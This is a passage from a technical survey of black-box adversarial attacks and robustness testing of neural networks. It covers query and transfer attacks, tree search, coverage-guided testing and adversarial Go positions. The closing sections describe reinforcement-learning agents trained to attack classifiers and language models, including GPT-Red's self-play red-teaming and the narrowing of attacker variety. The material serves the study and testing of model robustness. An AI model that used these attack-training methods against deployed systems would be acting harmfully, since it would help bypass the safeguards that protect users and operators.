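| Bandits | Scores | 44 (635) | 47 (662) | 8 (516) |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 31 (681) | 36 (637) | 13 (904) |

HopSkipJump needed about twice as many queries as Square Attack on the first two networks and succeeded less often. The average query counts understate the difference because they exclude images on which the attack failed. On the vision transformer, ViT-B/16, HopSkipJump still succeeded more often than Bandits, which had access to the scores, so a good method can partly make up for having less access.

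### Attacking a surrogate

An analyst who can make few or no queries can attack a *surrogate*, a substitute network whose weights are available. The analyst may download the surrogate, train it on similar data, or train it on the target's answers, which requires queries in advance. The analyst can then use a single query to check whether the resulting adversarial example also fools the target.

Such *transfer attacks* work to the extent that the two networks make the same mistakes. In the running example, attacking a surrogate with the margin 1.5 − 2·ReLU(x₁) leads to x₁ = 1, where the target also fails. Attacking a surrogate with the margin 1.5 − 2·ReLU(x₂) leads instead to (0, 1), where the target's margin is still 0.5. Both surrogates give the right answer at the centre, so agreement on ordinary inputs does not guarantee that attacks will transfer.

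The success of a transfer attack depends heavily on how the surrogate and target networks were trained. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested transfer attacks on ImageNet networks with changes of up to 4/255. The GHOST attack fooled an ordinary network on 49.36 percent of images with an ordinary surrogate, but on only 17.95 percent with a robustly trained one. Against Swin-L, a very robust transformer, it succeeded on 0.53 percent of images with the ordinary surrogate and 8.16 percent with the robust one. Across all the attacks tested, ordinary surrogates did better by 35 percentage points on the ordinary target, while robust surrogates did better by about 6 points on robust targets.

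This dependence can also change which of two defences looks stronger. One tested network, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, ranked second under AutoAttack. But several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled networks with simple adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suggest that the attacks transfer because its ordinary half resembles the surrogates.

Some attacks combine surrogates with queries. BASES attacks a weighted group of surrogates and uses the target's outputs to adjust the weights, so it searches over a few weights instead of thousands of pixels. TREMBA uses surrogates to learn a compact set of promising changes and then searches within that set. With ordinary surrogates, BASES succeeded on 81 percent of images and TREMBA on 90 percent against an ordinary ResNet-50, but against a robust one they succeeded on only 3 and 4 percent.

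### Query attacks on robustly trained networks

Every kind of black-box attack succeeds less often when the target has had adversarial training. The next table shows the percentage of images on which each attack succeeded against three robust ImageNet networks, as reported by Djilani and colleagues. SignFlip uses only labels, and LGV is a transfer attack that uses many slight variations of an ordinary surrogate.

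| Robust network | AutoAttack | Square Attack | SignFlip | LGV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53 | 20.58 | 4.60 | 2.27 |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84 | 16.05 | 4.29 | 2.92 |
| Swin-L | 25.98 | 8.65 | 1.65 | 1.03 |

Attacks with more access to the network succeeded more often. On the robust ResNet-50, Square Attack found fewer than half as many counterexamples as AutoAttack, which also uses gradients. Testing this network only through queries would have greatly overestimated its robustness. LGV fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 90 percent of images, but would have made the robust one look almost perfect. Djilani and colleagues also gave the hybrid attacks larger query budgets, but success rates on the robust network stayed far below those on the ordinary one.

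Robust networks also take more queries to attack. RIBA, a 2026 attack that uses reinforcement learning to search for a change to each image, averaged 107 queries on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 1,117 on one of the most robust networks on the RobustBench leaderboard. On the robust network, it succeeded on 18 percent of images, the same share as PGD with gradients. This is encouraging for black-box testing, but the comparison covers only 100 images, too few to rule out a difference of several percentage points.

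A low success rate may also mean only that counterexamples are hard to find. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, robust accuracy under Square Attack was 19.55 percent with adversarial training alone and 32.41 percent when it was combined with reinforcement learning. The paper suggests that the combination flattens the loss around each image, which slows a search by queries. Some of the gain may therefore come from making counterexamples harder to find rather than removing them, as in the flat triangle of the running example.

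### SobolBox and unproved claims of robustness

Verifiers can also use query methods. SobolBox, by Sarthak Das, came twelfth of 13 tools in the 2026 verification competition. The competition supplies every network in full, but SobolBox treats each one as a black box. Ladner and colleagues describe its procedure.

SobolBox begins with a *Sobol sequence*, a list of points that covers the allowed region more evenly than random sampling, and checks each point for a violation. If it finds none, it selects the areas where the outputs were highest or lowest, on the assumption that violations are most likely near the extremes. It explores these areas with *particle swarm optimisation*, in which a group of points moves around the region, each drawn to the best place it has visited and the best place any of them has found. A local optimiser called L-BFGS-B then improves the results, using successive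 slopes to estimate how the function curves. Finally, SobolBox searches around each optimum for counterexamples that the optimisers narrowly missed.

Covering the input space evenly helps most when a network has few inputs. With five inputs, as in the ACAS Xu networks, a grid with ten values per input has 100,000 points. With 3,072 inputs, a grid with only two values per input has more than 10⁹⁰⁰ points. SobolBox returns "unknown" for networks with more than 21,201 inputs, because its sequence generator supports no more than that.

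If SobolBox still has no counterexample, it checks the range of outputs it has observed against the property and reports that the property holds if that range contains no violation. This is not a proof, because the observed range can be narrower than the true one. In the running example with c = 1.5, a tool that sampled only the four points (±0.5, ±0.5) would measure margins between 0.5 and 1.5 and report that the network is robust, although the true range extends down to −0.5. SobolBox's optimisers would probably find that violation, but they could miss a narrower dip elsewhere. Bound propagation errs in the opposite direction, since the range it computes can be wider than the true one but never narrower.

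Ladner and colleagues therefore call SobolBox's positive verdicts high-confidence but unsound. Such verdicts are risky under the scoring rules because a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Reporting that a property holds raises the expected score only if the chance of a penalty is below 1 in 16. For problems with binary inputs and outputs, SobolBox uses a separate random search and never reports that the property holds.

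## Searching a tree of input changes

An attacker can also build a counterexample by searching a tree of input changes, such as turning one pixel white and then darkening another. Tree search suits attacks that can alter only a limited number of inputs. It also works when inputs take discrete values, as on a Go board.

In the running example with c = 1.5, suppose the first move sets x₁ to 1 or −1 and the second does the same for x₂. The tree has four leaves. The two under x₁ = 1 each have a margin of −0.5, and the two under x₁ = −1 each have a margin of 1.5. A search can try every leaf of a tree this small, but Wicker and colleagues put the size of the tree at roughly 10⁶⁰ for small images and 10⁴⁷⁰ for ImageNet photographs.

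### Monte Carlo tree search

To decide which branches to try, MCTS stores the total reward and the number of visits for each node, and repeats four steps:

1. Selection: start at the root and keep moving to the child with the best score, until you reach a node whose children are not yet in the stored tree.
2. Expansion: add that node's children to the tree.
3. Simulation: from a new child, make random moves until the run ends, and compute the reward.
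4. Update: add the reward and one visit to every node on the path back to the root.

The usual score for child j is

r̄ⱼ + √(2 ln n / nⱼ),

where r̄ⱼ is its average reward, nⱼ its number of visits and n the number of visits to its parent. The second term grows slowly while the search ignores a child and shrinks when the search visits it.

Suppose a violation in the example earns a reward of 1 and any other leaf earns 0. After one visit to each side, x₁ = 1 scores 2.18 and x₁ = −1 scores 1.18. The next four visits go to x₁ = 1, which lowers its score to 1.85 and raises the score of x₁ = −1 to 1.89, so the seventh visit goes to x₁ = −1. That visit doesn't help here, but in a larger tree a good branch may do badly on its first random simulation and need another visit.

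MCTS converges to the best path in a finite tree once it has explored all of it, which may take impractically long. The same steps can search other trees, such as those formed by the case splits inside a verifier or the time steps of a simulation.

### Choosing a feature, then a pixel

In Wicker and colleagues' game, the first player chooses a visual feature, which narrows the second player's choice of pixels. The features come from SIFT, an older image-processing algorithm that finds spots lighter or darker than their surroundings and needs no access to the network. SIFT gives each feature a position, size and strength. In the simulations, the first player favours strong features and the second favours pixels near the chosen feature's centre.

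A run ends when the network gives a wrong answer or the change exceeds the limit. The reward is 1 divided by the distance from the original image, so a counterexample with two changed values has a reward of 1/2 and one with ten has a reward of 1/10. The second player can cooperate with the first, oppose it or act at random. In the experiments, the players cooperated, and each move set one pixel to its lowest or highest value.

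With one minute per image, the search changed an average of 14.1 values per image on 1,000 handwritten digits and 9 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. JSMA, an attack that uses gradients to pick the most influential pixels, needed between 17 and 25, depending on the version and the images. The Carlini–Wagner attack changed fewer values than the search on the digits, with an average of 8.5. On CIFAR-10 it changed an average of 5.8 pixels, but each pixel has three colour values, so either this attack or the search could have changed fewer values.

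The researchers also attacked the winner of a public competition to recognise traffic lights in dashboard photographs. Each image has 37,632 values, and the search changed the network's answer by altering an average of 4.85 of them. It took about 0.3 seconds per image. The search also took 500 images that the network had not classified as green and made the network classify all of them as green, changing an average of 3.23 values. Each value could change by the maximum amount, so these results provide little evidence about robustness under a small ℓ∞ limit.

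Large networks for more varied photographs took more effort. Four examples on VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, needed between 113 and 287 changes.

### Turning a grid into a proof

*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) uses a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how fast the network's scores can change, to cover the gaps between the points that a tree search can reach. If the margin can fall by at most L per unit of distance, a point with margin m has no counterexample closer than m/L. A fine enough grid of such points covers the whole region.

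In the running example, the true limit is 2 per unit of ℓ∞ distance, but this isn't obvious from the network. Multiplying the sizes of the weights layer by layer gives a cruder limit. The input to each of the two hidden units can change by 2 per unit of distance, so the margin can fall by at most 4. With c = 2.5, a query at the centre proves only that the margin is at least 2.5 − 4 = −1.5.

Dividing the square into 25 equal cells and querying the centre of each is enough to prove that the network is robust. The cells are 0.4 wide, so every point lies within 0.2 of a centre and its margin is at most 0.8 lower than the margin there. The lowest margin at any centre is 0.9, where x₁ = 0.8, so the margin is at least 0.1 everywhere. A grid of 16 cells is not quite enough, because the lowest margin at a centre is 1 and the margin could fall by as much as 1 between a centre and the edge of its cell.

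This argument requires five points per axis, which would mean 5³⁰⁷² queries, or about 10²¹⁴⁷, for a small colour image with 3,072 values. Wu and colleagues prove that their method's computing time grows polynomially with the fineness of the grid but exponentially with the number of inputs.

They describe the approach as mainly black-box because the search itself only queries the network. But a trustworthy limit on the rate of change is usually computed from the weights, and they suggest tools such as CROWN for this. Queries alone can show that the rate is at least a certain value, but not that it is never higher. In the left triangle of the running example, every measured slope is zero, so an analyst who sampled only there would conclude that the margin never changes.

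### Closing in on the nearest counterexample

Wu and colleagues use their grid to estimate the distance to the nearest counterexample. The distance to any counterexample that MCTS finds is an upper bound on this value.

The lower limits come from A*, an algorithm widely used for route planning. A* explores grid points in order of the distance already travelled plus an estimate of the distance remaining. The estimate here is m/L, which never exceeds the true remaining distance. For c = 1.5 and L = 4, the estimate at the centre is 0.375, and the true distance is 0.75. If A* runs to the end, it finds the nearest counterexample on the grid. At any earlier point, the distance within which it has explored every grid point is a lower limit on the distance to that counterexample.

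A counterexample between grid points may be closer to the original input than any on the grid. The rate limit guarantees that no cell with a correctly classified centre contains a counterexample, so the difference in distance is at most half the diagonal of a cell.

The two limits stayed far apart in practice. For one handwritten 4, the upper limit on the Euclidean distance was 2.84 and the lower limit was 0.012. The lower limit is equivalent to changing one pixel by about 3 on a 0–255 scale. Each MCTS step typically took minutes, while the time per A* step grew from minutes to hours. With a fixed number of steps, the gap widened as the researchers let more of the image vary.

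Wu and colleagues also studied a version in which the first player opposes the second by choosing the feature that is hardest to exploit. In the running example with c = 1.5, that feature is x₂, since changing it alone never causes a violation. On a photograph of a ship divided into ten features, the search found a counterexample in every feature within a distance of 1.75. In three of the features, changing a single value was enough. On a speed-limit sign, MCTS found no counterexample in at least one feature. Wu and colleagues call that feature robust, though a failed MCTS search does not prove that no counterexample exists.

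Their tool DeepGame did well as an attack when they gave up the guarantee. They let A* overestimate the remaining distance, which steers the search towards likely counterexamples, and grouped pixels by how strongly each affected the network's output. The table gives averages over the first 1,000 test images in each set, excluding those the network misclassified before any changes. SafeCV is Wicker and colleagues' MCTS tool, and L0-TRE is another tool that computes upper and lower limits.

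| Tool | Digits: pixels changed | Digits: seconds | CIFAR-10: pixels changed | CIFAR-10: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.11 | 4.06 | 2.86 | 5.12 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 7.07 | 17.06 | 3.52 | 15.61 |
| L0-TRE | 10.85 | 0.17 | 2.62 | 0.25 |
| SafeCV | 27.96 | 12.37 | 9.19 | 26.31 |
| JSMA | 33.86 | 3.16 | 19.61 | 0.79 |

DeepGame changed far fewer pixels than SafeCV, but the tools use different search methods and different features, so the comparison does not show that A* is generally better than MCTS. SafeCV's average on digits is also about twice the figure its designers reported, which suggests that such figures depend heavily on the network and settings.

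### Searching for new activations

A tree search needs a signal for choosing which branches to extend. The methods above use the class scores or the distance to a counterexample. *Coverage-guided testing* instead prioritises inputs that make the network's hidden neurons behave in new ways.

The idea of coverage comes from software testing, where it means the share of a program's code that the tests have run. That measure is useless for a network, which runs nearly the same code on every input. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that a single random input usually covered all the code but fewer than 10 percent of the neurons. They defined *neuron coverage* as the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input.

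DeepXplore tests several networks that do the same job. It starts from an input that all of them put in the same class, c, and picks one network j to mislead and one neuron n that no test has activated. It then uses gradient ascent to raise

Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x) − λ₁Fⱼ(x) + λ₂fₙ(x),

where Fₖ(x) is the probability that network k gives to class c, fₙ(x) is the neuron's output, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the goals. Disagreement between the networks signals a likely mistake, so nobody has to label the new input. The method cannot detect a mistake that all the networks share.

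The changes imitate conditions such as different lighting or dirt on the lens. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left on a road photograph but turned right, towards the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. Across 15 networks, DeepXplore took about a second on a laptop to find each input that caused a disagreement. Its inputs also covered about 34 percent more neurons than the same number of random inputs.

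*TensorFuzz* (2018), by Odena and Goodfellow, uses a network's activations but not its gradients. It makes random changes to stored inputs and stores the result if its activations are far enough from any recorded before. The stored inputs form a tree that grows towards unfamiliar activations. According to *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), TensorFuzz did better than random search at finding inputs that caused invalid numerical results, inputs on which 32-bit and 16-bit versions of a network disagreed, and undesirable output from a small language model. The first two are faults of numerical precision, which analyses of local robustness do not normally cover.

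### Whether coverage tracks faults

High coverage is weak evidence of robustness. In the running example, the input (0.5, 0) activates both hidden neurons. With c = 1.5 the network classifies it correctly, so one passing test gives full coverage but misses every counterexample. Larger networks can also reach high coverage with few inputs. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100 percent neuron coverage. The result depends on the threshold, which partly explains why Pei and colleagues reported lower figures.

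Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared 25 measures on 100 networks and found that raising coverage did not help improve robustness. Coverage can even hinder a search, as in work by Harel-Canada and colleagues, described in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022), where using neuron coverage led to fewer test inputs.

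The best argument for coverage-driven methods is that they may find different faults from gradient-based ones. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) confirmed that coverage-driven methods are less effective than gradient-based ones. But they also found that retraining a network with gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that coverage-driven methods had uncovered.

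Researchers have kept proposing finer measures, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists new ones up to 2024. Some divide each neuron's range into sections and count how many the tests reach. Others count neurons that go outside their expected range. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested several such measures on language models, including BERT and Llama 2. They started with 5,000 correctly classified texts and added either altered texts that the model got wrong or similarly altered texts that it still got right.

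Coverage rose almost equally with the misclassified texts and the harmless ones. On models that generate text, the measure of neurons outside their expected range rose by 0.221 with the misclassified texts and by 0.216 with the harmless ones. Over all measures and models, the misclassified texts added only 0.32 percent more coverage. Coverage therefore rose mainly because the texts were new. Using coverage to guide test generation produced 4.56 percent more adversarial examples, a small gain for the extra computation. It was better at measuring how varied a test set is, and succeeded in most of the configurations tested.

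A newer measure, NLC, can fall when a test is added, because it uses the variance of each neuron's output and the covariance between neurons. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, give the example of two tests that produce outputs of 10 and −10, with a variance of 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, although the larger set has tested more. NLC's designers avoid this by ignoring tests that would lower the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the order lowered the value by up to 10.42 percent. NLC also has no maximum, so its value doesn't show when to stop testing.

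### Adding stones to a Go board

Go suits tree search because its moves are discrete. KataGo, a leading Go program, uses a network to suggest moves and estimate each player's chance of winning, and MCTS to look ahead. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* whether adding one or two stones that should make no difference could mislead KataGo.

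The researchers used a stronger version of KataGo, with 800 simulations per position, to test whether a change was harmless, because no distance measure defines that here. A stone counts as meaningless if adding it changes the stronger version's estimate of the chance of winning by no more than 0.1. The researchers also allowed stones only inside territory that one of the players already controlled, so that people could check the examples. The attack tries one stone first, and then one of each colour.

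The tree is only two moves deep, but checking every pair of stones at every point in a game would take too long. A stone that would gain something late in the game would probably have gained something earlier too, so the search works backwards from the end and skips stones it has already ruled out. It also runs the examiner on a new position only if the target's estimate there differs by at least 0.4 from the examiner's estimate for the original. If the stones are harmless, a smaller difference cannot lead to the required error of 0.5. This check removes more than 99 percent of candidates, and the whole method is usually over 100 times faster than brute force.

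The researchers attacked KataGo on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. The table gives the percentage of games in which they found a position that made KataGo misjudge who was winning or choose a losing move.

| KataGo's simulations | Misjudged: one stone | Misjudged: up to two | Losing move: one stone | Losing move: up to two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 100 | 100 | 84 | 100 |
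| 10 | 89 | 95 | 95 | 100 |
| 25 | 84 | 89 | 79 | 100 |
| 50 | 53 | 58 | 21 | 68 |

With 50 simulations, two stones misled KataGo in 58 percent of the 19 games. The paper's abstract describes this as the share in which KataGo played a losing move, but its detailed results give 58 percent for misjudged positions and 68 percent for losing moves, a difference of two games. More simulations gave KataGo more chances to find the right move, but ten or fewer simulations offered almost no protection.

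Three amateur players checked a sample of 100 examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 percent of cases. They recognised all the losing moves that the networks chose without looking ahead, but only 70 percent of those chosen with MCTS, which were subtler mistakes.

Many attacks succeeded because the network relied too much on which move came last. When Lan and colleagues averaged its suggestions over two orders of the same moves, the success rate of one-stone attacks that cause a losing move fell from 84 to 58 percent. For attacks using up to two stones, it fell from 100 to 89 percent. They could find positions that mislead a program, but they had no method for steering a game into one.

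## Training an agent to find failures

Most attacks start from scratch on every input. Square Attack needs about as many queries for its thousandth image as for its first, because it carries no information from one image to the next. Reinforcement learning lets an attack reuse what worked on earlier inputs. An agent attacks many inputs, stores what worked in the weights of its policy, and then applies the policy to new inputs.

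The learned splitting rules for Marabou reuse experience in a similar way. However, a bad splitting rule only slows verification, while a badly trained attacker misses counterexamples and makes a fragile network look robust.

### An image attack as an MDP

Domico and colleagues published their attack in 2025 and revised it in 2026. Each episode begins with a randomly chosen image and ends when the network misclassifies it or the agent runs out of steps. The parts of the MDP are as follows:

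- The state is the current image, its correct label and the network's scores for it.
- An action selects five of the image's values and changes each by up to 0.05 on a 0–1 scale.
- The transition makes the change, queries the network once, and keeps the new image only if it is an improvement.
- The reward is the size of the improvement, or zero if the transition discards the change.

The two agents define improvement differently. The fixed-limit agent, RL Max Loss, must keep the image within a Euclidean distance ε of the original, and the transition projects any image outside that region back into it. Its reward is the fall in the network's confidence, f(xₜ) − f(xₜ₊₁). In the 2025 version, f is the margin between class probabilities, or zero once the network is wrong; in the revision, it is the log-probability of the correct class.

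The minimum-change agent, RL Min Norm, has no fixed limit but pays for distance. In the 2025 version its reward is

w[f(xₜ) − f(xₜ₊₁)] + ‖xₜ − x₀‖ − ‖xₜ₊₁ − x₀‖,

where w sets how much confidence matters relative to distance.

In the running example with c = 1.5, suppose the fixed-limit agent raises x₁ by 0.5 twice. With the 2025 definition, f falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and then to 0, so the rewards are 1 and 0.5. Every other successful path also earns 1.5 in total, because f never goes below zero. Only discounting favours finding a failure in fewer steps. Each step multiplies the value of later rewards by 0.99, so a reward 100 queries away counts for 37 percent of its full value.

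With w = 1, the minimum-change agent would keep the move to (0.5, 0), which lowers f by 1 and adds 0.5 to the distance. It would discard a further move of 0.5, which adds the same distance but lowers f by only 0.5. A move of 0.25 from (0.5, 0) instead reaches the nearest counterexample, (0.75, 0), and earns a reward of 0.25.

The fixed-limit agent can't accept a loss now for a larger gain later, as reinforcement learning normally allows, because the transition discards every change that doesn't immediately lower the network's confidence. The agent is in effect a local search whose proposals come from a trained policy instead of a random generator.

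Domico and colleagues train the policy with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO). The policy network outputs a probability distribution over actions, and a value network predicts future reward. After a batch of attacks, PPO raises the probability of actions that did better than predicted and lowers the probability of the others, while limiting how much one update can change these probabilities.

### How much the training adds

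Because the transition filters out bad changes, even an untrained policy, which is effectively a random search, is a workable attack. In the 2025 experiments, which changed three values at a time by up to 0.01, the agents succeeded on an average of 65.6 percent of CIFAR-10 images in their first 100 episodes, compared with 69.1 percent for Square Attack. Training raised the agents' success rate by about 17 percentage points, to 82.2 percent in the last 100 of 5,000 episodes.

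Some of those points probably came from larger changes to the inputs, since the average Euclidean distance grew from 0.361 to 0.411. The median number of queries fell from 1,279 to 831 but stayed above Square Attack's 784. In the revision, training raised the success rate by up to 13.2 percent and cut queries by up to 16.9 percent.

The policies worked about as well on new images as on training images. In the 2025 version, the minimum-change agent succeeded on 87 percent of training images and 85 percent of held-out images, while the fixed-limit agent succeeded on 75 percent of each. The agents had therefore learned something about the network, not just about particular images.

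### Comparing the agents with Square Attack

The revised agents did best on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, with a VGG-16 network as the target. The table gives results on images left out of the agents' training.

| Attack | Images on which it succeeded | Average queries | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-change agent | 65% | 186 | 0.42 |
| Fixed-limit agent | 60% | 255 | 0.30 |
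| Square Attack | 48% | 273 | 0.30 |

The paper concludes that the agents outperform existing attacks by 17 percent, which matches the gap between 65 and 48. But the minimum-change agent altered the images 40 percent more than Square Attack did, and larger changes make misclassification easier. The fixed-limit agent is a fairer comparison. It was 12 points ahead of Square Attack at the same distance, but used only 7 percent fewer queries.

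The advantage also depends on the target. On CIFAR-10 with the vision transformer ViT-B/16, Square Attack was ahead, with 31 percent to 28.

### How many attacks repay the training

These query counts exclude training. In the 2025 version, training took roughly 5 million queries (5,000 episodes at around 1,000 queries each). The trained agents still used more queries per success than Square Attack, so no number of attacks would make up for the queries spent on training.

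The revised agents save queries. The table shows how many attacks on SVHN it would take to save as many queries as the 5 million used in training. The last two rows also count failed attempts, assuming each uses 1,000 queries.

| | Minimum-change agent | Fixed-limit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Queries saved per successful attack | 87 | 18 |
| Successful attacks needed | 57,000 | 278,000 |
| Queries saved per image, counting failures | 180 | 98 |
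| Images needed | 28,000 | 51,000 |

If training took only 1 million queries, all the break-even figures would be a fifth as large. Most would still be close to or above 10,000, the number of images in the whole CIFAR-10 test set. The calculation also assumes that the target network stays the same. A designer who retrains it after each round of testing may have to retrain the attacker too.

An analyst who owns the network will rarely find it worthwhile to train an agent just to save queries. At 20 milliseconds each, 5 million training queries take about 28 hours, and PGD needs no training. Training makes more sense for an attacker who targets the same closed system over a long period. Domico and colleagues suggest that the attacker could avoid detection by spreading the training queries over time or by training on a surrogate.

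### Earlier agents

Domico and colleagues list AutoAttacker (2019) among earlier attacking agents that chose from a fixed set of actions and rarely received rewards. They add that this work mostly optimised the change to one input at a time. *Universal Distributional Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attack with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied reinforcement learning to the setting where the attacker sees only the model's predicted label, and attacked time series as well as images.

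Agents had also reused experience on new images before 2025. In 2023, Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, in *Robustness with Black-Box Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 80 percent of a set of images and tested it on the other 20 percent. Their method, RLAB, divides an image into small square patches and ranks them by how strongly noise in each patch affects the probability of the correct class. The agent chooses a number N from 1 to 8. RLAB then adds noise to the N + 1 highest-ranked patches and removes it from the N patches where it helps the attack least.

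Removing noise lets the agent undo earlier mistakes. Sarkar and colleagues present this as an alternative to tree search that needs less computation. Once the network misclassifies the image, a clean-up stage removes any noise that isn't needed for the misclassification. RLAB succeeded on every image and used 31 to 42 percent fewer queries than Square Attack on three ImageNet networks.

That saving may be smaller than it looks, because the reported counts probably omit at least some of the queries used to rank the patches. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 12,544 patches of two by two. Testing each patch separately would take one query per patch for a single step, yet the budget for a whole attack was 3,500 queries. A later version, *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-Box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters*, lets users choose the kind of distortion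 and supports targeted attacks.

### Playing against the target

When the target is an agent, an attacker can cause failures without directly altering the target's inputs. An *adversarial policy* is an opponent trained to make the target do badly. Its moves change what the target sees, so it can steer a game towards positions that the target handles poorly. Lan and colleagues' search for misleading Go positions could not steer a game in this way.

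If the target's policy stays fixed, the two-player game becomes an ordinary MDP for the attacker. The target's responses are part of the transition dynamics, and the attacker's reward is roughly the negative of the target's. In the usual black-box version, the attacker sees only the state of the game and learns how the target behaves by trial and error, often over many millions of steps.

Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman, in *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much it helps to see inside the target as well. They used a football simulation in which each agent controls a team of 11. An agent earned 1 for scoring, lost 1 for conceding and gained 0.1 for each tenth of the pitch that it advanced the ball. The researchers trained 20 targets for 50 million steps each. They then trained four kinds of attacker against each target, also for 50 million steps:

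- A black-box control saw only the game.
- Another attacker also saw the probabilities of the target's possible actions and the target's estimate of its future reward.
- Another saw the activations of the last hidden layer that the target used for both its actions and its estimate.
- The last saw all of this information.

All three white-box attackers outperformed the control, and the two that had access to the activations did best. After 5 million steps, those two played as well as the control did after 50 million.

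This is an unusually clean test of what white-box access adds, because the attackers differed only in what they observed. None of them used the target's gradients. The target's activations contain no extra information about the game, because the target computes them from the same game state that the attacker sees. But an attacker that observes the activations does not have to learn how the target interprets the game or what it is likely to do next.

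The experiment is a limited test of robustness. Casper and colleagues count any policy that makes the target fail as adversarial, so an attacker's high score may partly reflect skill at football rather than a specific flaw in the target. They also trained the targets to play more predictably, which may have made the internal information more useful. The attackers received that information at the same time step as the target acted, which a developer can arrange but an outsider usually can't.

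The researchers also trained two simulated robots to move while white-box attackers disturbed the robots' actions. They then tested the robots without attackers, under 64 combinations of altered mass and friction. They found that training against white-box attackers could make a robot cope better with these changes than training against black-box ones. With the original mass and friction, all the training methods worked about equally well, although ordinary training seemed to do best on one robot.

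### Trained attackers for language models

A language model has no obvious ε, because replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Developers instead specify a kind of failure, such as leaking private data, and train another language model to write text that causes it.

GPT-Red (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published example of an agent trained to find failures. OpenAI trained it by *self-play* against a varied group of defending models that were learning at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and completing their original task. The training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs.

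GPT-Red is mainly a black-box attacker. It can query the defender a limited number of times and revise its attack before submitting it. Sometimes it also gets the defender's word probabilities, which is a form of score access. Automatic checks replace a distance limit by rejecting any attack that changes something a real attacker could not control. Rejected attacks receive no reward.

On scenarios from a public competition in 2025, GPT-Red found working attacks in more cases than the human testers had. It also worked in settings and on models it had not been trained on. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6, which became the company's most robust model up to then, but Wallace and colleagues say that robustness is still far from solved. A model that resists GPT-Red may still fail against attackers that behave differently, so the variety of attacks a trained attacker produces matters as well as its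 success rate. Wallace and colleagues list diversity as one of their three goals, along with generalisation and validity.

### Attackers that repeat themselves

Two studies from November 2026 found that reinforcement learning can make an attacker both more successful and less varied. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tried to reproduce an effect that Bullwinkel and colleagues had reported earlier that year. The attacker model had 14 billion parameters, and the defender model was smaller. The attacker wrote 16 attempts for each harmful behaviour, and a classifier judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

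The training method, group-relative policy optimisation, compares attempts within each group of 16. An attempt's *advantage* is

A = (r − r̄)/σ,

where r is 1 for success and 0 for failure, r̄ is the group's average and σ its standard deviation. If four of the 16 succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Four copies of one idea score exactly as well as four different ideas.

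Tava measured variety by converting each text into a vector that represents its meaning and averaging the distances between texts written for the same behaviour. After 24 updates of the attacker and 12 of the defender, this average had fallen by 37 to 39 percent in three runs. Over the same period, success on the first attempt rose from 0–4 percent to 58–85 percent.

The spread did not decline steadily, and in one run it had risen to 1.66 times its original value after two updates. Some of the later decline occurred because the texts got longer, and longer texts tend to lie closer together on this measure. Among texts of similar length, the decline is smaller, at 28 to 32 percent. The evidence covers only 26 behaviours, and Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results, so the stated uncertainty is probably too small.

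*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), a follow-up, looked for the cause by comparing ordinary training with two variants, one in which the defender never changed and one in which the attacker learned at half the rate. The table shows the share of the original spread that remained.

| Training | After 12 updates | After 24 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and defender both learn | 0.89 | 0.55 |
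| Defender frozen | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Attacker learns at half the rate | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The attacker narrowed sooner against a fixed defender than against a learning one, so a changing defender seems to delay the narrowing without preventing it. This suggests that the narrowing is not caused by the defender blocking one approach after another. The slower attacker kept more variety, partly because it had made less progress. However, each variant had only one run, and two of the runs already differed by 0.16 after two updates, while their set-ups were still identical.

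Tava attributes the narrowing to the reward. At all 72 updates of the three earlier runs, successful attacks were more alike than attacks overall. In the first half of training, new attacks that resembled a recent success were also 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed than others. Rewarding only success therefore pushes the attacker towards what already works. By the end of ordinary training, more than 80 percent of its attacks opened with the same four words. This explanation fits the records, but Tava did not test it by changing the reward.

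Narrowing does little harm if the aim is to refute local robustness at one input, because a single counterexample is enough. Narrowing matters more when a designer wants to know how many kinds of failure remain. Suppose the running example had the margin 1.5 − 2|x₁|, with counterexamples near both the left and right edges of the square. An attacker that always moves right succeeds every time, so rewarding success does not train it to try the left. If the designer then repairs the right side, the attacker fails every time and the network looks robust, although every counterexample on the left remains.

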